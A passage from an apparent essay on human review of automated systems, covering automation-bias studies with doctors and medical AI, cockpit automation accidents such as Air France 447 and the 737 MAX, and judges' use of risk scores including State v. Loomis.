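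Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, chose the model's values from legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from contract data, so the 1.77 figure deserves little weight. The first result depends on far fewer assumptions. A penalty for poor oversight works only to the extent that people can prove the oversight failed, and when the client cannot judge the output, that proof has to come from testing.

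### Many parties and their contracts

If responsibility belongs to everyone who can test a system, each of them may leave the testing to somebody else. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, according to Bettelheim's report on the AMA policy. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. A harmed patient may face the same problem in court. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, warns that the parties may blame one another and may already have shifted liability among themselves by contract.

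In an Alabama lawsuit over a death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The developer used as its defence a rule that sounds like a protection for patients.

Calabresi's principle does not forbid such contracts. A hospital that can test software cheaply might sensibly accept more of the risk in return for a lower price. But neither the radiologist nor her patient is a party to that agreement. The law can protect the patient by making each responsible party liable to him for the full amount and letting them divide the cost among themselves afterwards. The Product Liability Directive does this when several companies are liable for the same defect, and it stops them from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Hospitals could also include testing in the purchase contract,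 with an agreed maximum error rate on their own patients and the right to withdraw if the software exceeds it.

### The patient in the average

A system can pass an audit and still make many errors for a particular group of patients. Suppose it is wrong in 15% of cases for a group that makes up 5% of patients, and in about 0.26% of cases for everyone else. Its overall error rate is 1%. An audit of 300 random cases would include about 15 patients from that group and have a 9% chance of finding no errors among them. To rule out an error rate above 1% for the group alone, the auditor would need to check about 300 of its members.

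Auditors can do this only if they know which groups to look for and have enough data about them. Price notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. A radiologist might notice that the software does badly on patients with unusual anatomy or previous surgery long before an auditor does. That is a good reason to give her an easy way to report the problem, even if she can't tell which individual warnings are wrong.

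Some patients will be harmed even by a system that works equally well for every group. If REDMOD misses a man's cancer, knowing that it finds most others does not help him. He can fairly ask why the hospital used software that misses some cancers, what the alternative would have missed, and who decided that the trade-off was acceptable. Someone who took part in that decision should answer him, and that person will seldom be the radiologist who signed his report.

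## Whether doctors catch the errors of diagnostic software and AI

The dispute over who is responsible depends partly on how often doctors notice that software is wrong. Researchers usually test this by giving doctors cases with known answers, along with advice that is wrong for some of them. A doctor who gets a case wrong despite correct advice has made a false override, and one who gets it right despite wrong advice has caught and corrected an error. Many of these experiments therefore provide both of the rates that determine whether review helps, even when the papers do not report them in that form.

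### Wrong advice on scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps to determine what happens to the patient next. The researchers wrote a suggested category for each image and presented it as the work of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

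When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. The inexperienced group rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected about a fifth of the wrong ones, so these figures don't show that they could tell the two apart. They may have caught somewhat more of the wrong ones, since a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category. The very experienced group could clearly tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but it had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the society that published the study.

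Even the five very experienced radiologists would barely have improved on the software. Accepting all 40 of its suggestions would have left 30% of the ratings wrong. At the error rates in the experiment, review by these five would have left about 29% wrong, and review by the inexperienced radiologists about 38%.

The figures would probably differ in a hospital. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. Some of the false overrides may also have been small disagreements about borderline images. Every radiologist received advice on every image, so we cannot tell from the experiment which images they misjudged because of the advice and which they would have misjudged anyway.

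*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced stayed at 19. Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that made an image look more suspicious than it was. The groups in both experiments were small, but experience seems to help against false alarms.

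### Cancers the software misses

Experience may help less when the software gives no warning. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% when they worked alone but only 39% when they had the AI, which is their catch rate for these errors. They had the skill to find many more of these cancers, so the lower rate is due to automation bias. The figures don't include a false override rate, and the researchers put far more AI errors in the test than a clinic would see.

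Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a commercial AI system. Radiologists in Sweden read a set of old mammograms in pairs and discussed the doubtful ones, then did the same with AI support six weeks later. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. They also raised fewer false alarms. Half the women in the set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening, so the balance between missed cancers and avoided false alarms could be quite different in practice.

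The large Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI and no more false alarms, but this does not rule out automation bias. The radiologists may have missed some cancers because the software rated them as low risk, while the software drew attention to a larger number they would otherwise have missed. A patient whose cancer was missed because of the low rating is still worse off, and her radiologist could perhaps have found it without the software.

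### Advice from a chatbot

A chatbot can offer a full diagnosis, with reasons, in confident prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*, tested whether physicians notice when such a diagnosis is wrong. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, now an old model, alongside their usual resources. Half received the suggestions unaltered, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

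The physicians who received only error-free suggestions put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. On a broader score for the quality of their reasoning, the two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%.

The 76.1% figure covers both sound and flawed cases, so the catch rate can only be estimated roughly from it. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, it was right in about 62% of the flawed ones. The same reasoning gives a false override rate of about 10%. But only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Some of the others presumably reached the right diagnosis because they never saw the flawed advice, so the catch rate among those who did see it was probably below 62%.

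The trial had no group without AI, so the physicians with flawed suggestions may have done worse because the errors misled them, or only because they had less good advice than the other group. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students that did include a comparison without AI. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, which suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none, at least for novices. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none.

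### Whether the source of the advice matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. If they are right, experiments that compare correct and incorrect AI advice have measured a general human weakness, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for it.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, mostly early in their careers, from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays using written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

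Labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to the accuracy of the diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI system had produced it, but they were no better at resisting its errors. Doctors who say they distrust AI may therefore not be checking its advice.

The participants differed greatly. About 28% of the radiologists correctly diagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice, and about 28% got both wrong. The remaining 44% must have got one right, so the radiologists corrected about half of the wrong advice. The other physicians corrected about 38%. Gaube and colleagues also report that right advice improved accuracy by about 40% for radiologists and 38% for the others. If these are percentage points, the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis despite right advice in about 10% of cases, and the other physicians in about 25%.

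This test supports the objection, but the objection defends the software, not the doctor's review of it. If a radiologist also misses half of a colleague's errors, her signature is weak protection whoever gave the advice. Gaube and colleagues also mention two differences in how doctors receive advice in practice. The first is that a doctor usually asks a colleague only after looking at the case herself, whereas software may show its answer first, and she may then look mainly for features that confirm it. The second is that she can question a colleague.

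The rates from the three experiments can go into the earlier formula for when a review reduces the total number of errors.

| Reviewers and task | Wrong advice caught and corrected | Right advice overridden | AI error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 25% | 19% | 43% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 46% | 18% | 28% |
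| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 50% | about 10% | 16% |
| Other physicians, chest X-rays | 38% | about 25% | 39% |
| AI-trained physicians, written cases | about 62% | about 10% | 13% |

On these figures, software that is wrong in 5% of cases would make fewer errors alone than if any of these groups could overrule it. This assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the rates would stay the same with better software. Doctors who had learned that a system was nearly always right would probably override it less often, so they would reject fewer correct answers but also catch fewer errors. All of the participants were also answering test cases, most of them without the patient's full record, and their mistakes could not have harmed anyone. Even so, every group except the least experienced radiologists showed some ability to evaluate the software's output.

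### Rejecting advice that is right

A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, shows that doctors can gain little from good advice. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and their usual resources, the rest with only their usual resources. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

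Goh and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the physicians may have asked the model poor questions, settled too early on their own diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Each score also covers the reasoning on a whole case, so we cannot calculate a catch rate or a false override rate from the scores. They do show that a doctor may not diagnose better even with access to a model that outperforms her.

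Outside an experiment, doctors who override the software also take on extra work and may face legal liability. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an analysis in *The BMJ*, describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

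Like the radiologist who fears being sued, she then has a reason to accept even warnings she thinks are false. Doing so would lower both her false override rate and her catch rate. This pressure may grow. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article in which the ethicist Daniel Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims where AI may have played a part.

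### What a less accurate reviewer can add

In October 2026, Microsoft announced a system that is much better than generalist doctors at some diagnoses. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes the system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents work like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that doctors without reference materials correctly diagnosed 22% of the 304 hard cases. The comparison did not include the specialists or teams who would normally handle such cases. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at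 a Boston hospital.

Suppose one of these generalists, with her reference books, had to approve the system's diagnosis in 100 of the hard cases, and that her own chance of being right is 36% whether or not the system is right. The system would be right in 83 cases, and she would have misdiagnosed about 53 of those on her own. She would have correctly diagnosed about 6 of the 17 cases it got wrong. If she insisted on her own diagnosis whenever they disagreed, she would correct 6 errors and introduce 53. Accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%, the same as if she had worked alone.

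Her review would help only if she gave up her own opinion in nearly nine out of ten of the 53 cases where she was wrong and the system was right, and kept it in all 6 where she was right and the system was wrong. Her confidence would be a poor guide to which opinions to keep unless it was much higher in those 6 cases than in the 53. The emergency cases are a little more favourable to her, since she could correct about 9 errors and introduce 42. In either setting, the system's mistakes may fall mostly on the hardest cases, where she would do worse than her average and so correct even fewer of them.

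A reviewer who is less accurate than the system could still help in two ways. She may recognise a good diagnosis more easily than she can find one, just as people can often check the answer to a crossword clue they could not solve. She may also have information that the system lacks, for example that a blood result in the file belongs to another patient. Without either advantage, she would do best to accept every diagnosis, and her approval would not improve accuracy. Simulated cases leave out most of the mistakes that a reviewer could catch through extra information. Microsoft compared the AI's diagnoses with the doctors' own and did not measure how well the doctors could judge the AI's diagnoses, so neither rate can be calculated from its results.

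Sánchez suggests that AI helps doctors most where its output is easy to check. Colonoscopy software, for example, marks a spot on the screen, and the doctor can look at it and decide whether it is a growth. In one trial with 685 patients, such software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a complex diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one, which might explain why GPT-4 helped the physicians in Goh's trial so little. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no study has tested directly.

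A narrow task can still be hard to check, as REDMOD shows, and some errors cannot be seen in any single case. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez summarises, found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors received these alerts one patient at a time. A doctor who dismissed a false alert may well have used good judgement, but she could have done so every day without learning how many cases the model missed.

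### Whether doctors keep the skill to check

Doctors who rely on software for long enough may lose some of the skill they need to catch its errors. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 to detect growths. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed there without the AI, before and after its introduction (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

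The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, warns that other differences could still explain it. It is not clear how every patient in the later group came to be examined without AI. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many growths they find.

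A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the share after the AI was removed was no different from the share before it was introduced. The six experienced doctors stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout.

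The Norwegian results are consistent with a small loss of skill, but hardly with one as large as the Polish study suggested. The Norwegian study has weaknesses too, since three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and it counted polyps rather than adenomas. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, also presents the evidence as reassuring.

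The two results may be compatible. In Poland, the centres still used the AI for some patients but not others, whereas in Norway they no longer used it at all. A doctor who has the software on some days might look less carefully on the others, then look carefully again once she knows she will always work without it. Neither study tested this, but if it is true, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital that keeps its software running and relies on its doctors to find what the software misses.

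## Whether pilots catch the errors of cockpit automation

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, and the law makes one of them responsible for the result. The US rule *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the pilot in command, usually the captain, directly responsible for operating the aircraft and the final authority over it. In an emergency, that pilot may depart from any flight rule as far as necessary. Airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also make the airline responsible for operational control, which is the authority to start, conduct or end a flight.

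Pilots can usually check their automation better than a radiologist can check REDMOD. A false fire warning conflicts with the engine gauges, and a faulty altimeter shows a different altitude from the one across the cockpit. Because this evidence is available to pilots, if they still miss such errors, they probably checked too little or lacked time or practice.

### Following the aid

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave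 a wrong instruction in another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions. These errors are clear cases of automation bias because the students had perfect evidence on the screen and knew it was perfect.

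Students with the aid still performed better overall, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But the aid was right on 88 events, so a machine that acted on its own prompts would have done almost as well. The students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors but mishandled about 5 of the 88 events on which it was correct.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

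People who follow a wrong instruction from the computer may not have looked for other signs of the problem, or they may have seen that those signs were absent and trusted the computer more. Skitka tested this by giving 70 students a written scenario in which the computer and the gauges blamed different engines. When the students knew how reliable each source was, most chose the more reliable one, and they showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. But people answering a questionnaire have time to compare two reliability percentages, so the result may not carry over to a busy cockpit.

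### A second person, and someone to answer to

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Participants followed 54% of wrong instructions on average. If two people had each done so independently, both would have followed only about 29%. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which must have left them less time to watch the gauges. Still, the result is a reason for caution about rules that rely on a second reviewer, such as the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match.

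Telling participants that they must verify every instruction did not help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on missed events. Perhaps a warning about bias makes people check the aid's messages more carefully, which doesn't help when the aid misses something and gives no message.

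*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a simulator experiment with professional pilots. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. When the researchers looked back through the results, they found that pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that the feeling improved their work, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The lack of a significant effect from holding pilots accountable weakens the argument that making a radiologist answer for errors will make her more careful.

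The same experiment raises a problem for answerability, because pilots explaining their decisions afterwards tended to remember seeing evidence they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine might honestly tell investigators that the gauges had confirmed the fire. Flight recorder data can correct this kind of mistake, but a hospital seldom has a record of what a radiologist looked at before signing a report.

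### Losing practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its job. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But an operator who only watches loses practice, and the machine tends to fail when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal to handle. She also has to work out what the process is doing before she can act, because she has not been following it closely.

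Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a company installed the computer because it makes decisions better and faster than people, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" for the human monitor, who can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable.

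Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, but many of the same problems appear in cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, a later assessment, Strauch judges them still unresolved. Bainbridge's suggested remedies include regular practice by hand and computers designed to make decisions in a way and at a speed that people can follow. She thinks the response to failures that develop within seconds must be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says the process should not be built.

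In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills 16 airline pilots had kept by switching off different parts of the automation in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows pilots how to steer) turned off. Yet the group's ability to read the instruments and fly by hand was largely intact. Bainbridge had expected physical skills to deteriorate, so this is a partial exception to her argument.

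The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and introduced three instrument faults. When an altimeter was faulty, all 16 noticed that something was wrong, but 12 strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who never compared the faulty altimeter with the others.

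In the last test, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen pilots diagnosed the problem, but fifteen slowed down until the stall warning activated, and half the group triggered it at least four times. Practising for puzzling instrument readings in regular training made no difference to how well they did. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session triggered more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these mental skills only if they follow what the automation is doing. But they did not test the same pilots before their years of automated flying, so some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Each pilot also worked with a copilot who had instructions not to help.

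### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the captain was taking a scheduled rest and two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05.

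1. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the stall warning sounded briefly. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose.
2. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds. Neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The second copilot told his colleague several times to descend, but the aircraft kept climbing.
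3. After 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot at the controls applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then began to fall.
4. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers reject measurements of the wings' angle when the measured speed is very low.
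5. When the copilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

At first, the crew had enough information to save the aircraft, but it was hard to interpret. No message clearly indicated that the speed readings disagreed, and no display showed the wings' angle to the airflow. The speed on the left-hand screen was wrong for only 29 seconds. The procedure they needed was to set a safe nose angle and thrust, which did not require knowing which speed reading was right. Both copilots had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but never at high altitude. The crew had less than a minute before the aircraft left the range in which it could fly normally.

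Every stall warning on the flight was correct, so the copilots in effect overrode correct warnings. BEA suggests that they may have taken the first brief warnings for false alarms, or thought the aircraft was flying too fast. The warning also stopped as the stall worsened and returned when they began to respond correctly, which could easily have misled them further.

BEA criticises the crew's handling of the aircraft, but it also traces the accident to training, cockpit displays and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Other crews had repeatedly failed to use the procedure, and the industry had not noticed the pattern. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace that type of probe, and Air France had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. Regulators had rated a loss of airspeed readings as a "major" failure because they assumed pilots would diagnose it quickly,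 but BEA found that this assumption had not held.

In 2023, a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. It found that both had been negligent but could not establish with certainty that their negligence had caused the crash, and the case went to appeal. But in September 2026, the same court convicted Swiftair of manslaughter and fined it €225,000 over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026).

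### The Boeing 737 MAX

Nine years after the Air France crew ignored a correct stall warning, a Lion Air crew faced a false one. Their Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe MCAS.

Indonesian investigators found that Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew retracted the wing flaps, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, began pushing the nose down. The captain corrected it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections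 were too small. The aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The crew could feel the nose dropping, but they could not know that MCAS was the cause. They could have stopped it with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail surface. A crew on the same aircraft had used those switches the night before and landed safely. Their written report mentioned neither the switches nor the shaking control column, so the next crew did not learn from it what had worked.

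The pilots had twelve minutes in all, but they had to respond within seconds each time MCAS pushed the nose down. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and start to correct it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement alone, without the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. A committee of the House of Representatives later reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

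After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and US regulators reminded pilots of the switches. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used them to cut the power when the same failure occurred, but the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the manual wheel and bring the nose back up. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The pilots had identified the problem and knew the recommended remedy, but it did not work at that speed.

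The Indonesian report attributed the crash to Boeing's design, its certification, maintenance and the crew. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, but the American and French agencies objected that the Ethiopian report did not adequately cover the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at take-off thrust. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under a deal with US prosecutors, who had charged it with deceiving regulators about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only individual the prosecutors charged, a Boeing technical pilot. The pilots therefore did not take all the blame, contrary to what Elish's moral crumple zone might suggest, but investigators needed flight recorders and subpoenas to establish what others had done.

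### What aviation has besides a responsible pilot

In both cases, the safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a failure, and that assumption proved wrong. Aviation can discover such mistakes because it does not rely on the pilot alone.

Airliners carry duplicate instruments so that pilots and computers can compare them. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred comes from a shared cause such as ice, both will fail together about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Air France 447 lost all three of its airspeed readings to ice. A hospital can sometimes check an AI system independently with a blood test or a later scan. A second program trained on the same images is more likely to share the first one's errors.

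Certification limits how often a system may fail, and the limit is stricter when the result would be worse. US and European regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 hours. Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as major, so its assumption about pilots also affected how much protection the system needed. After the crashes, regulators kept the aircraft grounded until Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how often it could act.

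Testing alone cannot show that a system fails only once in a billion hours, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from how often each part fails and how the parts could fail together. They cannot do this for a neural network, which has no parts with known failure rates. Medical regulators assess AI devices before sale, but REDMOD missed 27% of early cancers in its tests, and nobody could reasonably hold it to an airliner's standard. The hospital therefore needs a plan for REDMOD's errors that does not depend on someone spotting each one.

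Simulators let pilots practise handling failures they may never face on a real flight. Testing radiologists on old scans would give them similar practice. But pilots' training also teaches them something safe to do while they are confused, such as setting a standard nose angle and thrust. Radiologists have no such fallback, though their hospitals could at least set a policy for them to follow.

Incident reporting may be the easiest of these safeguards to copy. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which American pilots report mistakes and near misses, and regulators generally do not penalise those who promptly report an unintentional violation. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but near misses are more common and can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. Hospitals could collect near-miss reports from doctors, but someone would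 have to look for patterns in them, a step that failed in aviation before the crash of Air France 447.

### AI in the cockpit

Regulators are still working out how to certify AI for aircraft. In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguished systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, which are harder to test because they change. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed guidance on making aviation AI trustworthy, covering systems that assist people or share tasks with them. The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply directly to certified aircraft systems, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

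In June 2026, the US rule on the pilot in command still applied no matter how much of the flying a computer did. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests, but a study for EASA found in 2025 that there was too little evidence that this would be as safe as having two. Skitka's results with students suggest that a second pilot may not catch many of the computer's errors, but a second pilot can share the work in an emergency and take over if the other falls ill.

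## Whether judges improve on risk scores in bail and sentencing

Students and pilots in the cockpit experiments often followed automation that was wrong. American judges, by contrast, often go against computer-generated risk scores, although they cannot tell at the time whether a score is right. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, finds no evidence so far that judges rely on the scores too much. The main question is therefore whether judges are accurate and even-handed when they depart from the scores.

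### How a risk score is built

Most risk scores are weighted checklists. Statisticians study the records of past defendants, find which facts were correlated with later offending, and give each fact a number of points. A probation officer or clerk adds up a new defendant's points, and the total determines the defendant's category, such as low or high risk.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the tool that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The state's sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. The tool gave points for age, sex, employment, marital status, type of offence and criminal record. Virginia wanted to keep the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest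 scores out of jail or prison, so the commission set the cut-off accordingly. If an offender scored below it, the judge saw a ticked box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The score itself was further back in the paperwork, without the reoffending rate for people with that score.

Bail judges in many places see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and eight or so facts about criminal history but not race or sex. It rates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and flags a high risk of violence. A formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation.

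Risk assessment tools predict only moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools, including the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Given one defendant who later offended or missed court and one who did neither, the tools would typically score the first higher 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included three scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, shown as bars on a scale of one to ten. The scores indicated a high risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending and of violent reoffending. The judge mentioned them, along with the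 seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he refused probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a secret calculation, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS should not have taken his sex into account. His expert witness pointed out that the judge did not know whether the program had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

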